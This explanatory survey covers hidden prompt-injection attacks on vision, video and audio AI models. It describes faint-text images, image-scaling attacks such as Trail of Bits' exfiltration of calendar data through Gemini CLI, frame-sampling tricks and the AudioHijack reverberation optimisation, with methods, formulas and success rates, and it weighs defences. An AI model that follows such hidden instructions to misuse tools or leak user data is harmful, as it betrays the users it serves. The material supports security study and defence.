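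Ding and colleagues tested captioning and question answering, with 100 images for each. When the attack tried to make the model produce a particular sentence, it succeeded 53% to 82% of the time on GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5, but at most 7% of the time on Claude 4.5. The standard for success was loose, because a language model scored how similar the output was to the attacker's sentence and any score above 0.3 counted. GPT-4o's average score was only 0.34 in captioning, but 0.82 in question answering.

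The noise contributed more to the attack's success than the text did. Removing the faint text lowered success on GPT-4o captions from 74% to 54%, while removing the terms that compare the image with $G$ lowered it to 22%. Ding and colleagues call the combined change imperceptible because it stays within the norm limit, but they report no test of whether people notice it.

The attack succeeded much less often when the user had a real task and the attacker needed an exact result. *Repeat-After-Me* reports a retest in which the user asked a question about a scanned document, and the attack had to make the model produce an exact tool call or reveal a private detail from its instructions. Gemini 3.1 Pro produced the tool call in 10% of trials, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 never did. None of the three models revealed the private detail in more than 1% of trials.

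Plainly visible text worked far better. *Repeat-After-Me* also varied the contrast and size of text it had optimised for each model, to measure how quickly that advantage disappears.

| Model | Default text | Nearly the colour of the page | 8 pixels high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 47% | 0% | 7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 47% | 0% | 5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 77% | 76% |

On two of the three models, an attacker had to choose between hiding the text and having it work, but there was little such trade-off on Gemini. Because the test counted only completed tool calls, the zeros may partly reflect cases where a model read the faint text but did not act on it.

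*Seeing Red, Thinking Bad* (Ide, Yamada and colleagues, 2026) measured reading separately by showing four open models single words at different contrasts. Accuracy rose sharply over a narrow range of contrast, much like a human psychometric function. The position of that range depended on the model and the font size.

Text can also go unnoticed by looking like part of the image. Zhang, Qadir and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support*, took ten surgical videos that showed bleeding and added text falsely stating that there was none. GPT-o4-mini-high detected the bleeding in 80% of trials without an attack. Its accuracy fell to 50% with either an obvious overlay or text styled like a readout from the equipment, and to 73% with small red text. On the other three models, both disguised versions reduced accuracy less than the obvious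 overlay did.

### Contrast sensitivity in people and models

Whether a person can see faint text depends on its contrast and on the fineness of its detail. For a pattern that alternates between two brightnesses, vision scientists usually calculate Michelson contrast from the luminance, the amount of light coming from each part:

$$C = \frac{L_{\max} - L_{\min}}{L_{\max} + L_{\min}}$$

They measure fineness as spatial frequency, the number of light-dark cycles that fit into one degree of the visual field. A degree is roughly the width of a little finger at arm's length. The contrast sensitivity function gives the inverse of the threshold contrast at each frequency $f$:

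$$S(f) = \frac{1}{C_{\text{threshold}}(f)}$$

A sensitivity of 100 means the observer can just detect a contrast of 1%. Human sensitivity peaks at around 4 to 6 cycles per degree and falls for coarser and finer patterns. The drop for finer patterns is why the small print on a billboard becomes illegible from far away while the headline remains clear.

Hernández-Cámara, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2025), in *Contrast Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models*, measured a comparable function for eight open models. They made images of random noise, each limited to a narrow band of spatial frequencies, at 160 contrast levels. They asked the models, in 25 wordings, whether the image contained a pattern. For each frequency they fitted a curve to the share of yes answers and took the contrast at which the curve reached 50% as the threshold.

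No model matched the human curve in both shape and scale, and correlations with it ranged from 0.31 to 0.86. Most models were less sensitive than people to coarse patterns, while some were more sensitive to fine ones. Fine detail is therefore the most likely place for a message that a model can read but a person cannot.

The study is limited as evidence about hidden text because detecting noise is a different task from reading letters. Counting yes answers also mixes a model's sensitivity with its readiness to say yes, which $d'$ is meant to separate. Some models changed their answers when the researchers reworded the question.

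Models also have no viewing distance, so Hernández-Cámara and colleagues had to assume that 64 pixels make up one degree of visual angle. A person who moves back from a screen, or views a large photograph as a thumbnail, loses fine detail that may still be in the file the agent receives.

The same study found that noise of the same size can affect a model very differently depending on its frequency. The researchers added noise to images in one frequency band at a time, keeping its 2-norm constant. Two InternVL3 models lost the most accuracy in image classification when the noise was at the frequencies to which they were most sensitive. A pixel norm is therefore a poor guide to what these models detect, too.

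People still read unusually formed letters better than models do. *Sorry Robot, Happy Human* (2026) describes 300 images that each contain two pieces of text, one drawn in contours and one in shading. Human readers got both completely right in 96.0% of the images, while the models read only one of the two. When the researchers reduced the images from 512 to 64 pixels across, people could read none of the contour text but still 98.7% of the shaded text. *Visible Yet Unreadable* (2025) found that models' accuracy also dropped sharply on cut or overlapping characters that people read easily.

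### The same five levels at two letter sizes

Suppose an attacker writes in grey 250 on a white background of 255. Every changed pixel differs from the original by 5 levels, so the infinity-norm is 5/255 whatever the size of the letters. On a display with a gamma of 2.2, luminance is proportional to the pixel value raised to the power 2.2. Relative to white, the grey has a luminance of

$$\left(\frac{250}{255}\right)^{2.2} \approx 0.957$$

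The Michelson contrast is therefore (1 − 0.957)/(1 + 0.957), or about 2.2%. Eye charts generally use Weber contrast, which divides the difference in luminance between text and background by the luminance of the background. Here it is about 4.3%.

The Pelli–Robson chart, a common eye test, measures the lowest contrast at which people can read large letters. Its letters are nearly 3 degrees high and get fainter down the chart. Adults with normal sight typically read them down to a Weber contrast of about 1.5% to 2%.

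Visual acuity limits how small a letter people can read. The 17 participants in *Unresolvable Pixels Contribute to Character Legibility* had an average acuity of −0.13 logMAR, which is the logarithm of the finest detail they could resolve, in arcminutes (sixtieths of a degree). A letter on an eye chart is five times as high as its finest detail, so the smallest letter they could read was $5 \times 10^{-0.13}$, or about 3.7 arcminutes, high. That limit applies to black letters on white, and paler letters have to be larger to be read.

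Now put the grey text in a photograph 2,000 pixels wide that appears 6 centimetres wide on a screen, viewed from 60 centimetres.

| | Large letters | Fine letters |
|---|---|---|
| Height in the file | 1,000 pixels | 20 pixels |
| Height on the screen | 30 mm | 0.6 mm |
| Height in the visual field | 2.9 degrees | 3.4 arcminutes |
| Infinity-norm of the change | 5/255 | 5/255 |
| Weber contrast | 4.3% | 4.3% |
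| Contrast needed to read it | about 1.5% to 2% | unreadable even in black |

A person with normal sight could read the large letters but not the fine ones. The fine text might still show as a pale streak, because closely packed strokes blur together and slightly darken the line. It would then count as "not understood" but not necessarily as "unnoticed". The example also does not show whether a particular model could read 20-pixel letters at this contrast. Zhu's faintest text differed from its background by 8 levels.

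How visible a pixel change is depends on the background as well as the size of the change. Text five levels darker than a mid-grey background of 128 has a Michelson contrast of 4.4%, twice that of text five levels darker than a white background. The norm can also overstate how visible coloured text is. Pure yellow text on white changes the blue value by the maximum 255 levels, yet its luminance contrast is under 4% because blue contributes little to brightness. Thin yellow letters on white are therefore hard to read, but no norm-bounded attack could use them.

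The right threshold also depends on the viewer. *Telling Is Not Seeing* (2026) describes an image filter that simulates the sight of 56 people with low vision. The filter uses a person's acuity and contrast sensitivity to calculate a contrast threshold for each size of detail, then removes whatever that person could not see. A similar calculation could estimate which parts of an image a particular user would miss.

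Using an off-the-shelf similarity score instead of the norm does not solve the problem. *A Cross-Modal Prompt Injection Attack against Large Vision-Language Models with Image-Only Perturbation* (2026) compares its noise-based attack with one that inserts a written instruction and optimises the text to be readable. On COCO images, the structural similarity index was 99.4 out of 100 for the inserted text and 73.1 for the noise. A sentence covers few pixels, so it hardly affects an average over the whole picture, even if any viewer could read it.

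### Hidden instructions on the web

Website owners and users already hide instructions for AI systems, mostly in the code of web pages. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses from an October 2025 crawl for known phrases, such as orders to ignore earlier instructions. After checking the matches, they confirmed injections on 9,676 pages, about eight per million. Two other search services brought the total to 15,387 injections on 11,722 pages.

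About 70% of these, or 10,779, were in places that a browser doesn't display. Of those, 7,887 were in HTTP headers, the technical information a server sends with a page, and others were in code comments and data meant for search engines. An agent that worked only from screenshots would not receive them.

The other 4,608 were in ordinary page elements. When the researchers opened those pages in a browser in January 2026, they found 2,703 injections hidden by styling and 236 in plain view. The rest had disappeared or were on pages that would not load. Low contrast was the most common way of hiding text, with 2,397 cases. Text was also covered with another element, placed outside the visible part of the window or shrunk to a pixel or less, and many injections combined several methods.

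Low-contrast text is the only one of these methods that closely resembles faint text in an image, and the survey probably overstates how much of it people would miss. It counted text as hidden if its contrast ratio was below 4.5, the usual accessibility minimum for body text. Grey 119 on white falls just below that ratio, but it is 136 levels darker than the background and most people can read it easily. The grey in the worked example has a ratio of only about 1.04. The survey searched the text of pages and not their pixels, so it missed any words inside images and gives no estimate of how common the attacks on GPT-4-turbo and other commercial models are outside the laboratory.

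Only 13 of the injections sought to extract secrets or a system's instructions. Many tried to protect personal or copyrighted material, expose automated visitors, or make scrapers produce rubbish, and 48 promoted job candidates, much like the applicant with the altered photograph. In a summarisation test on 13 models, the injections worked in 3.9% of trials when the models received plain text extracted from the page and in 1.1% when they received its HTML code. Khodayari and colleagues attribute the difference to extraction, which removes clues in the code that can show a model the text was hidden.

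### Screenshots in AI browsers

In October 2025, the browser company Brave published *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots*, in which Chaikin and Sahib describe an attack on Comet, Perplexity's AI browser. Comet's assistant lets users take a screenshot of a page and ask questions about it. The attackers' page contained instructions in faint light blue text on a yellow background. When the user took a screenshot, the assistant read the text, treated it as commands and carried them out with its browser tools.

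The attack needed no optimised noise and no knowledge of the underlying model. It also got around filters that check only a page's text, because the instructions were in an image. Chaikin and Sahib suspected that Comet used text-recognition software to extract the words, but they could not confirm this because Comet's code is not public. If it did, the software's ability to detect low-contrast text would matter more than the language model's.

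Brave reported the problem to Perplexity on 1 October and published it on 21 October. It showed that the attack is possible but gave no success rate or exact colours, and did not test how many people overlooked the text. The choice of colours is consistent with vision research, which shows that people see fine detail mainly through differences in brightness and much less through differences between blue and yellow. Yellow has a low blue value and light blue a high one, so the text probably changed pixel values by far more than the 8 to 32 levels that researchers use as limits for an imperceptible change.

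## Instructions that appear only after resizing or frame sampling

Resizing lets attackers avoid the trade-off between hiding text from the user and making it clear enough for the model to follow. AI systems often shrink large images before the model receives them, and an attacker can construct an image in which high-contrast text appears only in the smaller version, which the user doesn't see. *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems*, published by the security company Trail of Bits in August 2025, describes such attacks on Google's Gemini and several other products.

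Xiao and colleagues had already exploited the underlying flaw in *Seeing is Not Believing* (2019), which introduced image-scaling attacks. They made cloud image services from Microsoft Azure, Aliyun, Baidu and Tencent misclassify pictures. Trail of Bits used the same flaw to deliver instructions to systems that can act on them.

### How shrinking a picture can reveal text

To shrink a picture, software computes each pixel of the small version from some of the pixels in the large one. If it reads too few of them, a fine pattern in the original can become a completely different, coarser pattern in the result. Engineers call this aliasing. It also explains why a wagon wheel on film can seem to turn backwards: the camera records too few positions per turn to show the true motion. The Nyquist–Shannon theorem says that avoiding ambiguity requires a sampling rate at least twice the highest frequency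 in the signal:

$$f_{\text{sampling}} \ge 2 f_{\max}$$

Software that reads every fourth pixel can reproduce only patterns that repeat every eight pixels or more. Resizing methods usually smooth the picture first to limit aliasing, but some smooth it very little. *Adversarial Preprocessing* (Quiring, Klein and colleagues, 2020) attributes image-scaling attacks to this combination of sparse sampling and weak smoothing.

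The three common methods differ in how many pixels they read around each sampling point and how much weight they give them:

- Nearest-neighbour resizing copies the closest pixel and ignores the rest.
- Bilinear resizing averages four pixels, with weights that fall in a straight line with distance. If the sampling point is midway between them, each has a weight of 0.25.
- Bicubic resizing uses 16 pixels, with weights that follow a cubic curve. For a midway point, a common version of the curve gives the four central pixels about 0.32 each, the eight along the edges about −0.035 each, and the four corners 0.004 each. The central four therefore largely determine the result.

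If $\beta$ is the factor by which the picture shrinks in each direction and $\sigma$ is the width in pixels of the area the method reads, the share $r$ of the original pixels that can affect the result is at most

$$r \le \frac{\sigma^2}{\beta^2}$$

| Method | Pixels read per new pixel | Largest share used, shrinking by 4 | Largest share used, shrinking by 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest-neighbour | 1 | 6.25% | 1.6% |
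| Bilinear, fixed width | 4 | 25% | 6.25% |
| Bicubic, fixed width | 16 | 100% | 25% |
| Area averaging | all in the block | 100% | 100% |

Of the three imaging libraries that Quiring and colleagues examined, OpenCV and TensorFlow's own use the fixed widths. The third, Pillow, widens the bilinear and bicubic areas as the shrink factor grows, so neither method leaves out any pixels.

The attacker starts with an innocent picture $S$ and a small target picture $T$, and looks for the smallest perturbation that turns one into the other on resizing:

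$$\min_\Delta \|\Delta\|_2^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\text{scale}(S+\Delta) - T\|_\infty \le \epsilon$$

Here $\epsilon$ limits how far the resized picture may differ from the target, but it doesn't limit the change a user might see. Resizing consists only of weighted sums, so standard optimisation software can solve the problem without an AI model. The attacker needs to know the resizing method and the final size, but not the model's parameters. To identify the method, Trail of Bits sent each system test images, such as checkerboards and concentric circles, and examined the distortions. Once the text appears, the model reads it like any other writing, so the attack avoids the transfer problem that limits optimised noise.

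### One pixel in sixteen

Suppose software uses nearest-neighbour resizing to shrink a white greyscale picture from 400 by 400 pixels to 100 by 100. It keeps one pixel in 16, or 10,000 of the original 160,000. An attacker who wants black letters to cover a tenth of the small picture needs to blacken only the 1,000 original pixels that will become those letters.

| Change to the original | 0-norm | Infinity-norm | After resizing |
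|---|---|---|---|
| Blacken only the sampled pixels | 1,000 | 255/255 | Black letters |
| Write the same letters in solid black | 16,000 | 255/255 | Black letters |
| Write them 8 levels darker than white | 16,000 | 8/255 | Letters 8 levels darker than white |

The scattered dots and the solid writing have the same infinity-norm, even though only the solid writing is obvious at full size. A limit of 8/255 would rule out this attack. Nearest-neighbour resizing copies pixels unchanged, so no pixel in the small picture could differ from the original by more than eight levels. But because the attack exceeds this conventional limit, a model could be robust to every change within the limit and still receive the attacker's text in solid black.

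The 0-norm distinguishes the first two cases, but it doesn't measure whether people would notice the dots. From far enough away that the dots blur together, the letters give off 15/16 as much light as the white around them. That is a Weber contrast of 6.25%, well above the threshold for reading large letters, so the hidden letters would appear as pale grey writing if they were large enough on the screen. Shrinking by a factor of eight instead of four reduces the contrast to about 1.6%, close to that threshold. A textured photograph would also hide the dots better than plain white.

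Quiring and colleagues showed 36 people real photographs that had been altered to turn into different ones when resized. Participants had to say whether they could see the object in the original, the hidden object or an unrelated one. In photographs altered for OpenCV and TensorFlow, they missed the hidden object most of the time once the shrink factor exceeded five. They always spotted it in those altered for Pillow's bilinear and bicubic methods, because the attacker had to change so many pixels.

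This test is better evidence than a norm, but it measures recognition, so it comes closest to the "not understood" standard. A participant who noticed strange speckles but named only the original object would have counted as fooled. The changes are certainly visible on close inspection. In the abstract of a demonstration for AI Tinkerers, a co-author of the tool behind the Gemini attack promised to zoom in on an altered image and show the audience the changed pixels.

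### From an uploaded picture to a stolen calendar

That tool, Anamorpher, is open-source software from Trail of Bits that generates images for all three resizing methods. For bicubic resizing, it starts with a picture that has large dark areas and adjusts the pixels that the resizing weights most heavily. Shrinking the picture turns the adjusted background red, while the letters, which the tool leaves mostly unaltered, stay black and stand out.

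Trail of Bits used such an image against Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent. It had connected the agent to Zapier, a service that links applications such as calendars and email. The user uploaded the harmless-looking image, and the software shrank it before passing it to the model. The model followed the text that appeared and used Zapier to send the user's Google Calendar data to the attacker's email address. Gemini CLI did not show a preview of the image or ask for confirmation.

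Gemini CLI did not ask for confirmation because Zapier's default configuration marked its server as trusted, which approved every tool call automatically. According to Gemini CLI's documentation, whether the agent asks before using an outside tool depends on the user's preferences and on whether the tool's server is marked as trusted. Google argued, according to the podcast Daily Security Review, that the attack needs non-default settings such as automatic approval. This is compatible with Zapier's role, since Gemini CLI asks by default and a user who accepted Zapier's defaults would have turned confirmation off.

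Trail of Bits also carried out the attack on Gemini's web interface and API, Vertex AI Studio (Google's tool for developers), Google Assistant on an Android phone, and the agent service Genspark. Vertex AI Studio made the deception worse by showing the user the full-size picture while the model received the small one. The company reported no success rates or tests on viewers, so the demonstrations show that the attack is possible but not how reliable or well hidden it is.

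Its post doesn't mention a fix from any of the vendors. The Hacker News (2026) reported that Google later fixed a different flaw in Gemini CLI, which involved planted configuration files rather than resizing. Users must now mark a folder as trusted before the agent can read configuration files in it.

Zeeshan and Satti (2025), in *Chameleon*, tried to automate the attack by using Gemini 2.5 Flash's replies to adjust a perturbation. They report 87 and 91 successes in 100 trials for two versions of the method, although their abstract gives 84.5%. The evidence is weak because they used only 20 images. Success also varied little between resizing methods that read different pixels, so the perturbation may have disturbed the model even without resizing.

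They also call the changes imperceptible because their normalised 2-norm averaged 0.069 and 0.085, but report no test on people. The 1,000 black dots in the example above score 0.079. Shifting every pixel in that picture by 20 levels would look very different but gives almost the same score.

### Better resizing, previews and confirmation

Area averaging, which replaces each block of pixels with its mean, largely removes the attacker's advantage because the attacker has to darken a whole block to turn it black, which people can see. Quiring and colleagues designed two attacks against area averaging. Both always produced the attacker's picture after resizing, but parts of it were visible in every full-size image.

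Area averaging works because it resembles the way fine detail blurs when a person views a picture from a distance. The resemblance is approximate, since software usually averages stored pixel values while the eye averages light. Averaging still brings the model's input closer to what a person sees, without requiring a detailed model of human vision.

For systems that must keep a vulnerable resizing method, Quiring and colleagues built a filter that finds the pixels the method will read and replaces each with the median of its neighbours. It stopped all the standard attacks and restored the correct classification for at least 99.6% of the altered images. An attacker who knew about the filter had to change about 40% of the pixels around each sampled one before attacks began to succeed, which left obvious traces. A later paper, *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning*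 (Quiring, Müller and Rieck, 2023), found that detectors also performed well when only a small part of the picture was manipulated. This matters for hidden instructions because a line of text covers only a small part of an image.

Trail of Bits doesn't recommend relying on a safer resizing method, because attacks are not limited to the three common methods. It suggests limiting the dimensions of uploads instead of resizing them. That removes the mismatch if the limit matches what the model can accept. But phone cameras produce large pictures, so someone still has to shrink them. A user who does this with vulnerable software before uploading may make the attacker's text appear and not look at the result.

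If a system does resize images, Trail of Bits recommends showing users the version the model will receive, even in command-line tools. Users can then see text that appears only after resizing. A preview doesn't help when nobody is looking at it, such as when an agent collects images from web pages on its own, and it wouldn't expose a malicious image patch whose noise is just as faint in the preview.

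In the company's view, the strongest defence is to require the user's explicit confirmation before text in an image can start a sensitive action. In the calendar attack, asking the user before sending data to an unfamiliar address could have stopped the theft, however the attacker had hidden the instruction. This works only if users read such requests instead of approving everything. The abstract of the company's later Black Hat Europe talk, *Weaponizing Image Scaling Against Production AI Systems* (2025), also recommends the action selector pattern, in which the model can only choose from a fixed list of actions.

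### Text that survives averaging

In *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents*, Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2026) found a case that area averaging does not fix. They used an image generator to work letter shapes into textured scenes such as foliage or woven fabric. They then trained the generator further on the pictures whose text an open model could read at 64 by 64 pixels but not at 512 by 512.

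The finished pictures were tested on four commercial models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6. A trial succeeded if the model reported the text in the small version but not in the large one.

| Size after shrinking | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| 64 × 64 | 58.75% |
| 128 × 128 | 17.68% |
| 224 × 224 | 6.85% |
| 336 × 336 | 5.60% |

The attack therefore depends on much heavier shrinking than a system would normally apply to a picture it has to interpret. These figures also measure whether models read the text, not whether they followed it. Web agents that encountered the pictures took an action the attacker wanted in about 4% of runs, compared with about 2% in the baseline. The difference was only five or six runs in 300 for each of the two agents tested.

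In a separate test, area averaging left the success rate almost unchanged, at 67% instead of 68%, probably because the text lies in the coarse pattern of light and shade, which averaging preserves. Trail of Bits' images, by contrast, depend on isolated pixels, which averaging dilutes. People can also see coarse patterns, particularly in a thumbnail or from across a room. Zhao and colleagues do not claim that people would miss the text, and they tested the full-size images only on models.

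ScaleGuard, the researchers' own defence, compares the text a model reads in the full-size picture with what it reads in nine smaller versions, and rejects the picture if new text keeps appearing. It reduced the attack's success rate from 61.4% to 24.3%. After the researchers retrained the attack to evade ScaleGuard, the rate was 15.0% with the defence and 42.5% without it. ScaleGuard rejected none of the 110 clean pictures in the two tests. It treats any text the model reads at full size as visible to the user, so it could miss text that the model reads at every size but people do not.

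### Frames that only the model examines

Models also sample video in time, because even a two-minute video at 30 frames per second has 3,600 frames, far more than most models process. *Failures to Surface Harmful Contents in Video Large Language Models* (Cao, Song and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that takes 16 evenly spaced frames, or one every eight seconds. A four-second clip can fit between two of these frames, so the model receives none of it, although every viewer sees it.

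Cao and colleagues studied the reverse of a hidden instruction, which is content that people can see but the model misses. They inserted four-second clips of violence, crime or pornography into ordinary videos and asked five open models to describe the results. On average, the models failed to mention the clips in 91% to 100% of cases, depending on the type of content. Sampling probably doesn't explain all of these failures, because in the two-minute example a four-second clip in a random position would include a sampled frame half the time. The models also usually failed to mention harmful footage that the researchers had laid semi-transparently over every frame.

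An attacker hiding an instruction would instead want a frame that the model samples and viewers miss. If sampling is evenly spaced, anyone who knows the number of frames and the starting point can work out which ones the model will receive. Replacing one of those frames changes 0.03% of the video but a sixteenth of the frames the model receives. Viewers see the replaced frame for a thirtieth of a second, while the model receives it as a still image.

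Whether viewers notice a new frame in a video depends on how human vision responds to changes over time, which a norm on pixel values doesn't measure well. If the new frame is completely different, the infinity-norm is as large as it can be, but a measure averaged over the whole video hardly changes.

Whether viewers notice alternating frames depends partly on flicker fusion, the rate at which a flickering light starts to look steady. In bright conditions this is often around 50 to 60 cycles per second, though it varies with brightness, size and position in the visual field. Alternating two frames in a 30-frame-per-second video produces only 15 cycles per second, so a strong difference between them would flicker visibly. At 120 frames per second, the frames alternate at 60 cycles per second and may blend into one image for the viewer, while a model that samples either frame receives it unblended.

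A single inserted frame flashes only once, so the fusion rate does not determine whether people see it. Backward masking is more relevant, because an image can stop people from recognising a brief one shown just before it. In a video, the next ordinary frame could have this effect, especially if it is full of detail, and a change of scene might help hide the interruption. But people who cannot read a masked word may still notice that something flashed. A one-frame instruction could therefore meet the "not understood" standard but fail the "unnoticed" one.

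Sampling at unpredictable times would make the attack harder. If the model in the example still took a frame every eight seconds but started from a random one of the first 240 frames, it would have a 1 in 240 chance of sampling a single planted frame. To be certain that the model sampled the instruction, an attacker would have to keep it on screen for eight seconds or flash it repeatedly, and both would give viewers more opportunity to see it.

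Cao and colleagues excluded single-frame flashes because they wanted content that people could see clearly. Their results therefore cannot show whether viewers would miss a planted frame or whether a model would follow an instruction in it.

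## AudioHijack: instructions hidden as reverberation in recordings

*Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes AudioHijack, an attack on audio-language models, which accept sound as well as text. AudioHijack alters a recording so that the model does what the attacker wants, and shapes the alteration to resemble the echo of a room. Most recordings made indoors contain some echo, so few people would suspect tampering because a podcast or a meeting sounded slightly echoey.

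### An attacker who controls only the recording

The user gives an assistant a recording and a typed or spoken request, such as transcribing a meeting or identifying a piece of music. The attacker has altered the recording but cannot see or change the request. Chen and colleagues describe several ways the recording could reach the model. The user might upload a clip from the internet, the attacker might join an online meeting that an assistant is following, or an agent might collect media from web pages and messages by itself, in which case there may be no person listening who could notice the alteration.

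The attack requires white-box access to the model. The researchers argue that this is realistic because many developers publish their audio models, and some companies publish models closely related to those behind their commercial services.

AudioHijack optimises for the model's final output, as Bagdasaryan and colleagues did with PandaGPT. The attacker picks a target reply, such as a call to an email tool, and searches for an altered recording that makes the model produce it.

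To go beyond that proof of concept, Chen and colleagues had to compute gradients through models that turn sound into tokens, make one recording work with requests the attacker has never seen, and avoid alerting the user.

### Gradients through audio tokens

Some audio models pass continuous features from the sound encoder to the language model. Others first convert the sound into tokens from a fixed list. An encoder turns each short stretch of sound into a vector $e_t$, and the model replaces that vector with the nearest entry $c_k$ in a stored codebook:

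$$z_t = \arg\min_k \|e_t - c_k\|_2$$

The language model receives only the chosen entry's embedding. The attacker therefore has no usable gradient, because a tiny change to the sound usually leaves the same entry chosen and has no effect, while a slightly larger one may switch the entry and change the output abruptly.

A common workaround is to calculate the gradient as if the replacement had never happened. That fails here because the encoder's vectors and the language model's embeddings have different dimensions. Chen and colleagues instead use a technique called Gumbel-Softmax sampling, which gives every codebook entry a weight. In its standard form, with negative distances as the scores, the weight of entry $k$ is

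$$w_{t,k} = \frac{\exp\big((-\|e_t - c_k\|_2 + g_k)/\tau\big)}{\sum_j \exp\big((-\|e_t - c_j\|_2 + g_j)/\tau\big)}$$

Nearer entries get larger weights, $g_k$ is random noise, and $\tau$ controls how evenly the weights spread. The equation in the paper also takes the logarithm of the negative distance, which is undefined. The weighted sum of the entries' embeddings changes smoothly with the sound, so it has a gradient. The attack still runs the model on one entry at a time, as in normal use, and uses the weighted sum only to work out which way to change the recording.

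### One recording for many requests

A recording optimised for a single request often fails when the user asks for something else. To find out why, Chen and colleagues examined the model's attention weights, which determine how much each earlier token contributes to the next one. The recording received more attention in successful attacks than in failed ones, where attention had shifted to the user's request.

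Their main remedy is to optimise one recording over many sample requests, much as Aichberger and colleagues made universal image patches. If $M$ is the model, $\hat{x}$ the altered recording, $c$ a request from the sample set $C$, and $r$ the target reply, the loss is

$$L_{adv} = \mathbb{E}_{c \sim C}\, L\big(M(\hat{x}, c),\, r\big)$$

They also reward attention to the recording directly. Let $A$ be the attention that the tokens of the target reply pay to the recording, averaged over the model's layers and its attention heads, the parallel units that compute attention within each layer. The added loss is

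$$L_{att} = \max(\kappa - A,\, 0)$$

It falls to zero once attention reaches the floor $\kappa$, so the attack gains nothing from pushing attention higher.

Tests on Voxtral-Mini, a small open model from Mistral, separate the effect of the attention loss from that of using varied requests. Recordings optimised on one request in text and speech succeeded on new requests 18% to 65% of the time, depending on the goal. Success rates for those optimised on many requests always exceeded 77%. The attention loss added 11 to 33 percentage points to the first group's success rates but only 1 to 14 to the second's, so most of the benefit came from the variety of requests. Fifty sample requests were enough for success rates above 85%.

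### Echo in place of noise

When someone claps in a room, the sound reaches a microphone directly and then again, later and fainter, from the walls and furniture. A recording of that pattern is called a room impulse response. Once engineers have it, they can make any dry recording sound as if it came from that room by convolution:

$$(x * h)(n) = \sum_m h(m)\, x(n-m)$$

Here $x$ is the original sound and $h$ the impulse response. Each new sample is a sum of earlier samples, with the sample from $m$ steps earlier multiplied by $h(m)$. This operation only adds up delayed copies of the recording, whereas ordinary audio attacks add noise to it.

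AudioHijack divides the carrier into frames a fraction of a second long and convolves each with its own short kernel. All the kernels start as copies of a real impulse response, $\delta_0$, and the optimisation then alters them. The software overlaps and fades the frames to prevent clicks where they join, and restores the recording's original average loudness. A penalty keeps the result close to a naturally reverberated version:

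$$L_{pen} = \|\hat{x} - x * \delta_0\|_2$$

The attack minimises the sum

$$L_{total} = L_{adv} + \alpha L_{pen} + \beta L_{att}$$

The first term makes the model produce the target reply, the second keeps the change similar to ordinary echo, and the third keeps the model's attention on the recording. $\alpha$ and $\beta$ weight the second and third terms.

The penalty is still a 2-norm, but it measures distance from $x * \delta_0$, a different recording from the original. Plain echo therefore adds nothing to the penalty, however much it changes the waveform. This assumes that people will accept an echoey version of the recording as readily as the original. The penalty also sets no fixed limit on the distance, so the deviation can be larger if that lowers the other losses enough.

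The idea comes from *AdvReverb*, an earlier attack on speech recognisers and similar systems by some of the same researchers. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2023) found that their optimised kernels closely matched the real impulse response in its loud early part and differed mainly in the faint tail. The differences in the tail contributed most to the attack. Longer kernels made the attack succeed more often but lowered the predicted sound quality.

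### Results on 13 models

Chen and colleagues tested AudioHijack on 13 open models with roughly 2 to 9 billion parameters. The goals that didn't involve tools were to make the model claim it could hear nothing, refuse a harmless request, state something false, give the user a phishing link or adopt a persona. They tested each altered recording with 100 new requests, for 13,000 trials in all. Three language models judged whether each reply showed the intended behaviour. On average, 84% to 94% of replies did, depending on the goal.

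SpeechGPT was much more resistant, at 15% to 42%. Chen and colleagues attribute this to its list of only 1,000 audio tokens, which leaves the attacker few inputs to choose from. The other two models that rely entirely on audio tokens have more than 16,300 each and were as vulnerable as the rest, so converting sound into tokens offers little protection by itself. The researchers didn't test their explanation by varying the list's size in one model.

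For tool misuse they used three models that can call tools and gave them four: web search, file download, calendar and email. The success rate here is a product,

$$\text{success} = P_i \times P_s \times P_e$$

where $P_i$ is the share of trials in which the model called a tool, $P_s$ the share of those calls with correct syntax, and $P_e$ the share of correctly written calls that ran with the intended tool and arguments.

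| Attacker's goal and form of the target reply | Ultravox-v5 | Phi-4-Multimodal | Voxtral-Mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search, as a structured call | 99% | 92% | 96% |
| Web search, in plain words | 100% | 91% | 91% |
| File download, as a structured call | 100% | 83% | 95% |
| File download, in plain words | 86% | 78% | 89% |
| Read the calendar, then email it, in plain words | 95% | 83% | 59% |

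The paper's headline success range of 79% to 96% comes from these tests on three models, not from all 13. Averaged across the three, the calendar theft succeeded 79% of the time and the structured web search 96%. The calendar theft succeeded least often on Voxtral-Mini because the model often asked the user to confirm before sending the email.

*AudioHijack* was almost as successful at making models carry out an action as at making them output the intended text, unlike *AgentHijack*. An audio model that calls a tool by name doesn't have to find the right window or type into it, which probably explains much of the difference.

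The recording's length matters more than the user's wording. The attack's success rate fell only slightly when user requests exceeded 100 tokens. On Voxtral-Mini, the attack still worked at least 63% of the time for every goal with 7.5-second recordings, and at least 75% with 10-second recordings. For longer recordings, the researchers altered 15 seconds of each clip and tried to make Gemma-3n, the smallest model, claim that it could hear nothing.

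| Length of the clip | 1 min | 3 min | 5 min | 7 min | 9 min | 10 min |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 97% | 85% | 76% | 73% | 63% | 58% |

The unaltered sound competes for the model's attention, as the user's request does. Altering 30 seconds of the ten-minute clip brought the success rate back to 89%. The test used one small model and one of the simplest goals, so it is weak evidence about whether an instruction to call a tool could be hidden in a recording of an hour-long meeting.

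On two data-centre graphics processors, optimisation took 32 minutes for the one-minute clip and 107 minutes for the ten-minute one. This is consistent with lead author Meng Chen's remark, quoted in Futurism's *The Quiet Place*, that half an hour is enough to make a signal the attacker can reuse whatever the user says.

### Transfer to Microsoft and Mistral services

The researchers then sent recordings made on local models to three commercial services, one on Microsoft's Azure and two from Mistral. They supplied the same tools as before but did not know how the services described those tools to the model.

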